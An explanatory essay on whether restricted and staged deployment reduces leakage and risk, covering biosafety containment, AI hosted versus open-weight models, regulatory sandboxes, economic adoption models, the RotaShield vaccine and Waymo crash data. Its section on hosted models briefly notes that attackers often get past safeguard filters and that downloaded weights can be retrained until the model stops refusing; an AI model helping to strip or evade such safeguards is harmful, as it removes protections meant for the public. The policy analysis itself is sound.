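# Containing a New Technology: Whether Restricted and Staged Deployment Reduces Leakage and Risk

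## What does it mean to contain a new technology, and what counts as a leak?

Containing a new technology means keeping it and its effects inside a setting whose limits someone controls, such as a sealed laboratory, a few city districts, a list of approved customers or a computer service that the maker runs itself. Biologists applied the idea to genetic engineering at the Asilomar conference of 1975. Drug regulators restrict new medicines to small trials before sale. Vehicle regulators now do something similar with driverless cars, as do AI developers with their most capable models.

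The usual motive for containment is a lack of evidence. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field that more than 100 experts advised on, describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, in which acting too early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed to serious harm. Containment appeals to them because it allows some use and learning before anyone commits to wide use.

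The most exact definitions come from international texts on modified organisms. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety* defines "contained use" as an operation inside a facility or other physical structure, under specific measures that "effectively limit" the organisms' contact with the outside environment and their impact on it. A text from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe, UNECE (2005), omits both the physical structure and the word "effectively". It covers any activity, including transport, storage and disposal, in which people use specific measures to limit an organism's contact with the general population and the environment. Read strictly, the Protocol's wording excludes a laboratory with faulty seals, so contained use can never fail. The question of how often containment works makes sense only under the UNECE wording.

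### What the limits restrict

Containment can restrict where a technology operates, who may use it, what it can do, or how much of it there is.

Limits on place are the oldest kind of containment. Microbiology laboratories handle samples in a safety cabinet, inside a room designed to keep the organism from the outside world, with four biosafety levels of increasing strictness. A robotaxi company applies a looser limit when it keeps its cars to streets it has mapped. Software can be run in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to stop a program from affecting anything outside it.

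Limits on people restrict access to vetted users. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), for instance, proposes tiers of access to AI based on the user's purpose (learning, exploration or frontier work), with regulators rather than developers running the tiers. Such limits depend on the discretion of the people admitted. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, points out that a developer who lets approved researchers download a model cannot fully monitor whether they share a login or send the file to a colleague.

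A limit on function leaves the technology in use but blocks some of its abilities. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes how Google's cloud service for analysing images could recognise faces, but only those of a particular set of celebrities. Developers can often reach the same goal by limiting either what the technology does or who can use it. In one of Shevlane's examples, a developer who does not want a language model used for medical diagnosis can strip medical text from the training data, or leave the model alone and turn away customers who want it for diagnosis.

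Limits on scale cap how many units are deployed or how much money is exposed. In July 2026 the US vehicle safety regulator, NHTSA, allowed the company Zoox to put up to 2,500 robotaxis a year into commercial service for two years. Under *INFO 248 Enhanced regulatory sandbox*, from Australia's financial regulator, ASIC, a firm may test certain financial products without a licence for up to 24 months, with at most $10,000 from each retail client in certain products and $5 million in total exposure across all clients.

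Real schemes usually combine these limits. The Zoox permission caps the number of cars, but the company also needs separate approval from each state, which limits where they can operate. According to the law firm Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026), the regulator can also issue operating authorisations that expand as the driving system matures.

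Staged release usually means widening access in steps, each conditional on what the previous step showed. Solaiman uses the phrase more loosely, for releases that proceed over a predetermined period, as when OpenAI published its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months. A fixed timetable gives researchers time, but the next step goes ahead whatever early users find. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), a catalogue of safety measures for AI, describes a conditional release. The developer first opens the model to trusted partners or the public through a service it controls, looks for dangerous features, and perhaps trains the model further. It hands over the model itself only if it is confident that the remaining systemic risk is minimal.

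A regulatory sandbox lets firms try new products on a limited scale under a regulator's supervision, often with some rules relaxed. *AI regulatory sandboxes* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, traces the idea to British regulation of financial technology in 2016. *Chapter VI* of the EU AI Act now requires every member state to have an AI sandbox running by 2 August 2027. Each firm agrees a time-limited plan with the authority, and if the plan includes trials in real conditions, it must specify their location, population and duration. Despite the shared name, a regulatory sandbox has little in common with a technical sandbox, which isolates a program from other computers. A firm in a regulatory sandbox offers its product to real customers, sometimes ones it would otherwise have no right to serve.

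### Hosted models and downloadable weights

The way a developer offers an AI model determines which limits are possible. A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone with a copy can run the model and alter it. A developer can keep the file on its own servers and let people send requests through a website or an API (application programming interface), which lets other programs use the model. This is called a hosted model. If the developer instead publishes the file for anyone to download, it is an open-weight model. Bengio and colleagues list seven levels between fully closed and fully open. At one of the middle levels, customers can fine-tune a model, meaning train it further for their own purposes, without having the file.

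Shevlane explains the difference between hosting and publishing by treating software as both information that people can copy and a tool that people can use. Hosting lets people use the tool without giving them the information. He calls this arrangement structured access. It needs rules about who may do what with the model. It also needs barriers, because the rules do little if users can get round them by modifying the model or building their own version of it.

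When a user sends a request to a hosted service with a safeguard filter, a separate program on the provider's server typically checks it for forbidden subjects and either blocks it or passes it to the model. The model, which the developer has usually also trained to refuse certain requests, then produces a reply, and another filter may check that reply before the user sees it. The provider can also log the traffic, close an account, tighten the filter or withdraw an ability that has turned out to be dangerous. Bengio and colleagues report that developers have made their safeguards more robust but that attackers still get past them at a high rate. A user who gets past them obtains an answer but not the model itself, and the provider can fix the filter for everyone at once.

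None of these safeguards come with a downloaded model. A person who runs the weights on a private computer can leave out the filters and retrain the model on harmful examples until it stops refusing. The most durable limits are those the developer builds in before training ends. Bengio and colleagues note that filtering harmful material out of the training data can be ten times more effective against such retraining than defences added afterwards, though the model may also lose some useful abilities.

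### Three kinds of leak

Leakage is escape from the controlled setting, and it happens in three ways that call for different remedies.

In the most familiar kind of leak, the technology itself gets out. In 2022 Stability AI released its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted service and planned to publish the weights later. Solaiman records that the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release, so the company lost control of when they became public.

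A capability can also get out without the original leaking, if somebody copies it or recreates it independently. Researchers at Microsoft built a chatbot, DialoGPT, whose replies were often offensive. They published the model but withheld the final piece of code it needed to produce text. Shevlane observes that users therefore either got no text at all or found a substitute for the missing code online and had a fully working chatbot.

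A leak can also occur when the activity moves to a place with a weaker restriction or none. Marcelin warns that Europe's national sandboxes will differ in resources and strictness, and that AI companies might choose the less strict ones. This is a forecast. In August 2025, Spain was the only one of the 27 member states with a sandbox in operation, so companies had almost no choice.

An organisation that monitors only its own security will notice when its technology escapes but miss other kinds of leak. It can record no escapes while the same capability spreads from a rival's laboratory or a neighbouring country. Counts of escapes therefore understate leakage, most of all for technologies that others can easily reproduce.

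### What makes a leak serious

The harm from a leak depends first on whether what escapes can multiply by itself. If it can't, the harm is limited to roughly the amount that escaped times the harm each unit can do. If it can, the amount that escaped soon stops mattering. If every infected person infects two others, a single escaped case leads to 1,024 new cases in the tenth round of infection, and a laboratory that worked with a tenth as much virus would have gained very little. Limits on quantity therefore suit robotaxis but give poor protection against viruses.

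The next property is whether anyone can recall what has escaped, which would make a mistake temporary. Published information cannot be recalled. Shevlane considers this a serious problem because developers find it hard to forecast a technology's effects, and because those effects change as other tools appear. Bengio and colleagues describe partial remedies for model weights. Websites that host the files can take them down, which deters casual misusers, but anyone who has already stored a copy keeps it, and the developer cannot force a correction onto that copy.

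The value of containment also depends on independent replication, meaning whether others can make the technology without access to the original. If many people can, a leak adds little to what the world already has, so even preventing every leak achieves little. Containment then provides lead time, the interval between the first restricted use of a capability and its availability to people outside the restriction.

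| What escapes | Does it multiply by itself? | Can anyone recall it? | Can others make it independently? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A toxic chemical | No; a fixed amount spreads and thins out | Partly; crews can clean up a spill near its source, rarely a gas that has dispersed | Usually, given the recipe and the ingredients |
| A virus | Yes, in living hosts | No; quarantine and vaccines can only check its spread | With difficulty; a few skilled laboratories can, and nature may produce something similar |
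| A drug | No | Mostly; the maker can withdraw stock, but not doses already taken | Yes, for a competent manufacturer who knows the formula, unless a patent forbids it |
| A file of model weights | No, but people can copy it at almost no cost | No, once others have stored copies | A few well-funded developers can |

Weights are more like the virus than the drug, with some differences. A copied file does nothing until someone runs it, and Solaiman notes that consumer hardware is unlikely to support the largest models. Training a leading model also costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but enough developers can afford this that Bengio and colleagues put the best closed models less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones on prominent tests. The weights row describes only weights that have left the developer's control. While the developer hosts the model, it can withdraw access from every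 user at once, so publishing the weights changes the recall column from yes to no.

### Reduced risk compared with what, and for whom?

Whether containment reduces risk can depend on whether it is compared with immediate wide use or with no use at all. Hunton reports that Zoox's cars do not comply with parts of eight federal safety standards, so the company could not have put them into commercial service without its exemption, which is capped at 2,500 cars a year. Compared with a ban, the exemption adds whatever risk those cars carry, minus the risk of the journeys they replace. Compared with unlimited sales, the cap reduces risk. Regulatory sandboxes that relax a rule also allow something that would otherwise be prohibited, so a ban is the natural comparison for them too. An AI developer that keeps a model behind a filter is more often free to publish the weights, and the natural comparison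 is then with wide release.

The comparison should also account for other people's behaviour. Bengio and colleagues describe a test based on marginal risk, the amount by which a release raises risk to society beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. Under this test, a developer gets no credit for withholding something that anyone can already get. They also point out that a series of releases, each adding an acceptable amount of risk, can add up to a large increase. For example, ten releases that each raised the yearly chance of some disaster by one percentage point would together raise it by ten points, even though each would look minor compared with the one before.

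The total risk also doesn't show who bears it. A firm in the Australian sandbox must tell its clients that some of the normal protections will not apply to them, and ASIC generally expects it to carry insurance and belong to a complaints scheme. Those clients knowingly take on extra risk, up to a fixed sum, while everyone else waits to see how the product performs. But when robotaxis are on trial in a city, nobody asks each pedestrian for consent. A trial can lower the risk to a country as a whole while raising it for the people who live where the trial takes place.

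## Why would starting small reduce harm?

The usual argument for starting small begins with a problem that David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can avoid a technology's harms only if they learn of them while they can still change the technology, which rarely happens. Edge's short online essay *The Collingridge Dilemma* quotes him on the early stage: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the effects are plain, change is slow and expensive.

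*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) retells Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change the design of cars or the way people used them, but nobody could have predicted air pollution or the problems with lead in petrol. By the time those problems were obvious, so many other technologies depended on the car that changing it meant changing many of them too.

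Collingridge advised making decisions that are easy to correct rather than relying on better forecasting, which he thought would not solve this problem. With such decisions, people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and it does little damage before they undo it. A small trial fits this advice well because it exposes few people and leaves few others dependent on the technology.

Croy objects that the ability to correct mistakes costs money, so a developer has to decide how much to spend on it. That depends on how bad the mistakes are likely to be, which Collingridge says nobody can know at the start. People who could not foresee smog in 1908 could not have budgeted for monitoring it either. Croy concludes that the advice works only where people can make at least rough predictions, and he thinks they often can. The effects of the electric car in 1990, for example, were much easier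 to forecast than those of the car in 1908. This part of the debate deserves more attention. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, find that writers on responsible innovation cite the dilemma far more than they engage with Collingridge's work.

Collingridge's problem is that a new technology's harms are uncertain and its wide use is hard to reverse. Information about the harms is therefore more useful before wide use than after it, and a limited trial provides that information while keeping any harm small. If wide use were easy to undo, people could start wide and retreat when something went wrong, and if a trial revealed nothing, it would only delay the benefits.

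### A worked example

Suppose that a new technology has a 20% chance of being harmful. If it is safe, full use yields a benefit of 10 in each of two periods. If it is harmful, full use yields no benefit and causes a one-time harm of 100. Doing nothing is worth zero.

Immediate full use has an expected value of 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 100 = 16 − 20 = −4. A regulator who has to choose between full use and a ban should therefore ban the technology, even though it is probably safe.

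Now suppose the regulator can limit use in the first period to 5% of full scale. This trial yields 5% of the benefit if the technology is safe and does 5% of the harm if it isn't. If the technology is harmful, the trial has an 80% chance of detecting this, in which case the regulator stops. If the trial finds no harm, the regulator allows full use in the second period.

| Case | Probability | Outcome | Contribution to the average |
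|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.8 | 0.5 from the trial, then 10 | +8.4 |
| Harmful, and the trial detects it | 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 | −5 from the trial, then nothing | −0.8 |
| Harmful, and the trial misses it | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 | −5 from the trial, then −100 | −4.2 |

The total is 8.4 − 0.8 − 4.2 = +3.4, so the staged plan does better than both immediate use and a ban. The trial period on its own makes a loss, since 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.6. All of the gain comes from the second period, when the regulator can act on what the trial found.

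The result depends heavily on how well the trial detects harm. If 80 of 100 technologies like this one are safe and 20 are harmful, a trial that detects harm with probability 0.8 catches 16 of the harmful ones and passes 4, so about 4.8% of the 84 that pass are harmful. Full use of a technology that has passed is then worth about 0.952 × 10 − 0.048 × 100 = +4.8.

If the trial detects harm with a probability of 0.3, it catches 6 harmful technologies and passes 14, so 14.9% of the 94 that pass are harmful. Full use after a clean trial is then worth 0.851 × 10 − 0.149 × 100 = −6.4, so a clean result no longer justifies it. The regulator would stop whatever the trial found, so there is no point in running it. A regulator who ran the trial and went ahead regardless would get −0.6 from the first period and 8 − 14 = −6 from the second. The total of −6.6 is worse than the −4 from immediate full use,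 because the trial holds back most of a period's benefits and prevents little harm. With these numbers, the probability of detection must exceed 0.6 before a clean trial justifies full use, and 0.63 before the whole plan is better than a ban.

The example also assumes that a trial at 5% scale does only 5% of the harm. But a virus that escaped from a small trial could do the full harm of 100. The plan would then be worth at most 0.8 × 10.5 − 0.2 × 100 = −11.6, much less than immediate full use.

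Suppose that with probability p the technology leaks at the start of the trial and goes straight into full use. The staged plan is then worth (1 − p) × 3.4 + p × (−4) = 3.4 − 7.4p. This is better than doing nothing only if p is below 3.4 ÷ 7.4, or about 46%.

That threshold assumes that a trial creates a risk of a leak and a ban does not. If somebody else is also developing the technology, and it would spread with the same probability under a ban, the ban is worth −4p. The staged plan is then better by 3.4 × (1 − p), which is positive unless a leak is certain. So the risk of a leak counts against a trial only to the extent that the trial increases it.

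The threshold also depends on when the technology leaks. Suppose it can escape only after the trial, once the regulator has found it harmful and stopped it. A leak then lowers the payoff by a further 100 in the 16% of cases where the trial detects harm, so the plan is worth 3.4 − 16p, and the threshold falls to about 21%. A leak at this stage can only do damage, whereas an early leak brings forward the benefits if the technology turns out to be safe.

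### If waiting reveals the harm

Several economists have built formal models of this problem, which differ mainly in where information about harms comes from. In models of learning by waiting, it accumulates as time passes, however little anyone uses the technology, while in models of learning by doing, it comes only from use.

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) assume learning by waiting. Their model economy has many sectors, and each can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have seriously harmful uses, which counts as a disaster in the model. Nobody knows whether the disaster will come, but if it is coming, it has a constant chance of striking each year. When it strikes, the sectors using the new technology suffer damage in proportion to its capability, and some of them cannot switch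 back.

For a planner who cares about everyone, it makes sense to adopt the new technology in a sector when

α·Q_N − Q_O > μ·λ·η × [ Q_O ÷ (ρ − g_O) − (α − δ)·Q_N ÷ (ρ − g_N) ]

The left side is the extra output the sector gains today. Q_N and Q_O are the quality of the new and old technologies, and α is how well the new one suits the sector. On the right, μ is the current estimate of the chance that a disaster is coming, λ is the yearly rate at which it would strike if so, and η is the chance that the sector could not switch back. The bracket is the loss from being stuck, which is the output the old technology would have produced from then on, plus the amount by which damage (δ) exceeds the new technology's output. The terms with the discount rate ρ and the growth rates g convert those future flows into a present value.

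As years pass without a disaster, μ falls and the new technology's advantage over the old one grows. The condition therefore holds first in the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage. Under mild assumptions, adoption starts slowly and speeds up once people are fairly sure that no disaster is coming.

Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with rough numbers. They set the initial chance of a disaster at 20%, double the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, to include lesser harms. They assume that a disaster, if one is coming, takes 20 years to strike on average, that half of the sectors using the technology cannot switch back, and that yearly damage is between one and five times a sector's output. If the new technology's growth rate is 0.6 percentage points above the old one's, full adoption takes about 40 years. Under the condition above, the same numbers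 imply that no sector should adopt for about the first 18 years. If no disaster has happened, the estimated chance that one is coming falls to about 8% after 20 years and 3% after 40.

Faster growth in a technology can justify slower adoption. When the growth advantage is 1.8 percentage points instead of 0.6, full adoption takes almost 60 years. Damage grows along with capability, so it is worse to be stuck with a harmful technology that is improving quickly. A short delay also loses little of the total value of fast growth, because most of the benefits lie far in the future. This holds only when the damage in a sector exceeds what the technology produces there. If the damage is smaller, faster growth speeds up adoption.

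Private firms adopt too early in this model because they bear only part of the damage. Sectors may also adopt in the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-made disinformation on social media, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for the platforms. A uniform tax slows adoption in every sector but cannot change the order. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore consider what they call a regulatory sandbox, in which firms in less dangerous sectors choose freely while the regulator bans the technology elsewhere until a set date. They prove that some such sandbox always improves on no regulation.

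This supports restricting a technology by sector, but not trials. In the model, learning does not depend on use. The safer sectors go first because they can profit at little risk, and the other sectors learn nothing from their experience. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this assumption by arguing that people can recognise many misuses without widespread adoption, but they accept that early use might speed up learning or add to the risk. Their sandbox also requires a regulator who already knows roughly which sectors are the most dangerous, which is the kind of foresight Collingridge thought impossible early on. The 40-year and 60-year figures are best read as illustrations, since they rest on parameters that the two economists say are hugely uncertain.

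### If only use reveals the harm

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) makes the opposite assumption. In its model, a single planner chooses how widely people use AI in each of two periods. Every unit of use brings a benefit b and, if AI is harmful, a larger damage d. The chance that the first period reveals the harm equals the scale of use in that period, so full use always reveals it and use at 5% of full scale reveals it 5% of the time.

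Under this assumption, a small trial is almost worthless because the regulator learns very little from it. In the worked example, a 5% trial with a 5% chance of detection would catch only one of the 20 harmful technologies.

If the planner can reverse adoption, Gans finds that the best choice is either full use at once or none. Full use is worth b − μd in the first period, where b is the benefit, d is the damage and μ is the chance of harm. In the second period the planner knows whether AI is safe and continues only if it is, which is worth δ(1 − μ)b, where δ is the weight on the second period. Full use is therefore worthwhile when μ is below (1 + δ)b ÷ (d + δb). (The January 2024 manuscript prints a minus sign in the denominator, which is inconsistent with its own formulas.) With a benefit of 1, a damage of 4 and a weight of 0.9, full use is worthwhile up to a chance of harm of about 39%,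 compared with 25% if nobody could learn anything. Between those two figures, the planner accepts an expected loss in the first period in order to know whether AI is safe in the second.

If the planner cannot reverse adoption, starting small becomes attractive again. With the same numbers and a 20% chance of harm, an optimistic planner would adopt fully if it could learn nothing. If it can learn, it does best to begin at about 69% of full use, because whatever it adopts now stays even if it proves harmful. A slightly pessimistic planner, who puts the chance of harm at 26%, would adopt nothing without learning but does best to begin at about 47% with it. Learning from use can therefore speed up adoption as well as slow it. Gans also considers learning in a laboratory, with no public use, which never gives the planner a reason to speed up.

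Gans concludes that a pause on AI is not necessarily the cautious choice, because it can also delay the discovery of harms. He expects laboratory evidence to carry over well to real use for medicines and building codes, but badly where people change their behaviour in response to the technology. For example, generative AI might demotivate students at first but give them better teaching in the long run, a benefit that a short test would miss.

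His assumption that a trial reveals harm only in proportion to its size is weak. A developer who watches 5% of users closely may learn much more than 5% of what there is to know, and the worked example depends on this, with 80% detection at 5% scale. He also assumes that full use reveals every harm within a single period, although some harms take years to appear however many people are exposed. Faster adoption would increase the damage from such harms without revealing them sooner.

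### If the firm knows more than the regulator

In those two models everyone learns the same things at the same time. In practice a developer usually learns about its technology before the regulator does, and it may want to keep going when the regulator would want it to stop. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, study a single developer that learns privately as it develops a technology further. The developer gains more from success than society does, or bears less of the harm. The regulator doesn't know what the developer will learn, or how fast, so Koh and Sanguanmoo look for the rule that does best in the worst case.

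The solution is a fixed, one-time fee and a hard quota on development. The quota maximizes the combined expected gains of the developer and regulator, given what both know at the start. The fee equals the developer's expected gain from developing up to that quota.

Until the developer reaches the quota, the fee doesn't distort its choices. The developer paid the fee upfront and owes nothing more for each further step, so it stops only if it learns something bad about the technology. If the news is bad enough to stop a developer that is more eager than society to continue, society would want it to stop too. A tax on each step could instead make the developer abandon a project that was going well for everyone.

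The quota protects against what Koh and Sanguanmoo call weak optimism, where the developer is confident enough to continue but a regulator with the same beliefs would stop. In the worked example, full use after a clean trial with 30% detection is worth −6.4 to society, but a firm that bore only half of the harm would value it at 0.851 × 10 − 0.149 × 50 = +1.1 and go ahead. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that the worst case for a regulator is often a technology whose harms are rare and extreme, such as a pandemic or a market crash. Each period without harm makes the developer just confident enough to continue, so without a quota the regulator's expected loss can grow without limit.

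The quota also stops projects with excellent evidence. Koh and Sanguanmoo accept this because, in the worst case, no schedule of taxes can separate developers with strong evidence from those with weak evidence. They would let the quota change as the regulator learns, but only in response to the regulator's own beliefs, so a regulator with more expertise can loosen it sooner and with better reason.

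They read the fee and quota as a regulatory sandbox, though real sandboxes cap the number of customers or the money at risk more often than development itself. In the model, the regulator plans only for the worst case, but a regulator with a fair idea of what developers tend to learn might do better with a rule designed for those circumstances. The regulator still has to set the first quota from an initial guess about the harm, so Croy's objection to Collingridge applies here too.

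A quota limits how far a developer can scale but not how fast, so a developer could use its whole allowance before any slow-developing harm appeared. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, address this by allowing the firm to learn both by scaling up and by waiting at the same scale. Neither can replace the other, because some side effects appear only after enough time at a large enough scale. Scaling up can't be undone, and waiting delays the benefits.

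The rule that does best in the worst case here is an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how much the firm can scale up in each period, which the regulator adjusts as information comes in. Below the cap, the firm pays nothing and chooses its own pace. If it scales up more slowly than the cap allows, it must see value in keeping its options open. Society values that caution at least as much, because it bears relatively more of the harm or enjoys less of the gain.

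Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that, when the technology has a finite number of possible scales, this is the only worst-case-optimal rule that a regulator would never have reason to abandon halfway. This matters because a firm that expects the rules to change can adjust its behaviour to influence the change. They add that moving slowly also gives time to build defences such as vaccines or safety techniques, and that the model can include this benefit so that the regulator considers both when setting the cap.

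Koh and Sanguanmoo derive the form of the rule, but the regulator works out the cap from its own forecast of benefits, harms and future evidence. They also leave open who should decide on the limits and how anyone would monitor and enforce them.

### What the models assume about leakage

All four models treat irreversibility as central, but the technology never escapes a limit that someone has set in any of them. In Acemoglu and Lensman's sandbox, firms in a restricted sector do not use the technology until the ban ends. Gans's planner chooses the level of use directly, so nobody adopts AI without permission. Gans does mention that one country can learn from adoption in another, which tempts each to let the others go first. Both of Koh and Sanguanmoo's models have a single developer, who faces an infinite penalty for exceeding the limit, with no rival to copy the work and no other country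 to move it to.

These assumptions matter most for learning by waiting, because it needs the restriction to last. A regulator who keeps a technology out of every sector for 18 years gains from the delay only if nobody else supplies it. In AI, closed models lead open-weight ones by less than a year, which leaves less than a year to learn by waiting. At Acemoglu and Lensman's rate of learning, one year without a disaster lowers the estimated chance of one from 20% to about 19%, which would hardly change any decision. A well-designed trial could still be worth running in that year if the harm it tests for appears that quickly.

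## How much can a limited trial reveal about wide use?

The worked example assumed that a trial at 5% of full scale had an 80% chance of revealing a harmful technology. A real trial's chance depends mainly on how many people take part and how rare the harm is. If each user has a chance r of coming to harm, a trial of n users has a probability of about 1 − e^(−nr) of producing at least one case. For a harm that affects one user in 10,000, the trial needs about 16,000 users to reach 80%. It needs about 9,200 to reach 60%, and below that level a clean result in the example did not justify full use. For the trial to reveal the harm, somebody must also notice a case and connect it with the technology.

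### What a clean result leaves possible

Even when nobody in a trial is harmed, the risk may still be well above zero. Medical researchers use the "rule of three" to estimate how high it could be. If none of n participants is harmed, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the rate of harm is about 3/n.

The rule follows from a calculation. If the true chance of harm is p, the chance that all n people escape it is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. If the true rate were higher than this, a trial with no harm would happen less than one time in 20. The approximation works for samples above 30, according to *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers.

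| Users, none of whom came to harm | Highest rate still plausible | Cases at that rate among 100 million users |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 1,000,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 100 |

These figures are upper limits, and the true rate may be far lower. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of methods in drug safety, regulators want companies to use the rule when they state the frequency of a side effect discovered only after a drug went on sale. This can make a side effect that never appeared in the trials look more common than it is. If the trials included only 300 people, for example, the rule gives a limit of 1 in 100, however rare the effect is.

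The calculation also assumes that the researchers would have noticed the harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a study that found no harm to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. If the researchers would have caught only half of all cases, the limit doubles to 6/n, so the true rate could be as high as 1 in 500 even if no incident was recorded among 3,000 users. If the harm takes five years to develop, a one-year trial won't detect it, however many users take part.

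### RotaShield

The vaccine RotaShield caused a harm of about the size that ordinary trials miss. It protected infants against rotavirus, the leading cause of death from acute gastroenteritis among young children. American regulators licensed it in 1998, and the government's advisory committee on immunisation recommended it for routine use.

During the trials, a few vaccinated infants had developed intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into the next and blocks it. *Rotavirus vaccination and intussusception*, a review of the evidence, explains that researchers had not designed the trials to assess this risk and that the cases were too few to be statistically significant. The manufacturer, Wyeth, still listed it on the package insert as a possible side effect. Officials also prepared a search for it in the national database of suspected vaccine reactions.

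Within a year of RotaShield's introduction, the database held 15 reports of intussusception in vaccinated infants, and officials suspended the vaccine's use. A national study then compared infants with and without the condition and found a higher risk in the 3 to 14 days after vaccination. Wyeth withdrew the vaccine in October 1999. Later studies put the risk at about one extra case per 10,000 infants, according to *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine*. *Rotavirus Vaccines*, a history of the field, gives a range of one in 4,670 to one in 9,474.

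The rule of three understates how hard this harm was to detect, because intussusception also occurs without any vaccine. Between 18 and 56 of every 100,000 American infants develop it in their first year. Among 10,000 vaccinated infants, a trial would record about two to six cases unrelated to the vaccine over a year, plus one that the vaccine had caused. Researchers could not identify that case without a large comparison group or careful attention to timing.

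The trials did not establish the risk, but their few early cases gave officials a reason to look for it. Without those cases, the package insert would have had no entry for it, no one would have prepared a search of the database, and the pattern might have taken much longer to recognise.

New rotavirus vaccines reached the market only after eight more years of research. *Evaluation of the Intussusception Risk after Pentavalent Rotavirus Vaccination in Finnish Infants* reports that the trials of the two main successors, RotaTeq and Rotarix, included more than 60,000 infants each, enough that a risk on RotaShield's scale should have shown up. Neither trial showed one. If half the infants in such a trial receive the vaccine, a risk of 1 in 4,000 produces seven or eight extra cases, but a risk of 1 in 10,000 produces only three. So the trials were stronger evidence against the upper end of RotaShield's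 risk range than against the lower end.

After licensing, researchers found a smaller risk. *Assessment of risk of intussusception after pilot rollout of rotavirus vaccine* cites studies in the United States, Australia, England, Mexico and Brazil that estimated it at about one to six extra cases per 100,000 infants. In one trial of 60,000 infants, that would mean zero to two extra cases.

Even pooled trials can include too few cases to measure a rare harm precisely. *Association Between Rotavirus Vaccination and Risk of Intussusception Among Neonates and Infants* pooled 25 trials of the later vaccines, with 200,594 infants. Within about a month of a dose, 11 vaccinated infants and 9 who received a placebo had developed intussusception. With so few cases, the 95% range for the vaccines' effect runs from roughly 8 fewer cases per 100,000 infants to 10 more. That range includes both no effect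 and all the effects that the later studies found.

The trials of India's own vaccine, ROTAVAC, were also too small to assess the risk of intussusception. Health officials first introduced the vaccine in a pilot rollout, and researchers monitored three states for the condition. They found no increase within 21 days of any dose. Such a pilot limits the number of infants exposed but can include far more than a trial.

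### Driverless cars in a mapped area

Unlike a drug trial, which limits who takes part, a driverless-car service limits the conditions in which its cars may drive themselves. Engineers call these conditions the operational design domain. They include the streets, speeds, weather and hours of operation, and the company widens the domain one city or type of road at a time.

*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), published by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that American insurers fund, describes how Waymo expanded city by city. The company, which began as Google's self-driving project, opened its robotaxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and, on a limited scale, Austin in 2024. Waymo tests each new version of its software against its own acceptance criteria before putting it on the road.

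Regulators control part of the staged rollout of self-driving cars. In California, a company needs permits from the Department of Motor Vehicles to test with a driver, to test without one and to operate commercially. It also needs permission from the Public Utilities Commission to charge passengers.

Waymo publishes a running comparison between its cars and human drivers. The latest edition covers 271.3 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, up to June 2026. The cars had 0.67 crashes with an injury per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. Crashes with a serious injury or a death were 95% less frequent, but that figure is based on about three such crashes, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers.

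Waymo counts the crashes that federal rules require it to report, and takes the figures for human drivers from police records in the same areas. It leaves out freeways, where it has driven few miles, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury figure to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people never report to the police. Without this adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%. The method comes from peer-reviewed papers and the data are public, but Waymo did the analysis itself.

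The IIHS study is independent of Waymo, although it relies on the company's mileage figures. It used federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024, excluding duplicates and incidents that were not real crashes, and counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 of these in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers. Injury crashes were 81% less frequent, almost the same reduction as in Waymo's own analysis.

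| City | Injury crashes, Waymo's analysis to June 2026 | Police-reportable crashes, IIHS analysis, 2021–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 71% fewer | 76% fewer |
| San Francisco | 90% fewer | 35% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 65% fewer | 71% fewer |
| Austin | 84% fewer | 4% more |
| All cities in the analysis | 82% fewer | 68% fewer |

The IIHS figure for Austin means little. It is based on only about 555,000 miles, according to the trade magazine Collision Repair Mag. At the average rate for the four cities, human drivers would have two or three crashes over that distance.

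*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises a Waymo study that found 80% fewer injury crashes at 7.1 million miles. The advantage has therefore held steady while the mileage grew almost fortyfold, which suggests that the early results were a good guide for frequent kinds of crash.

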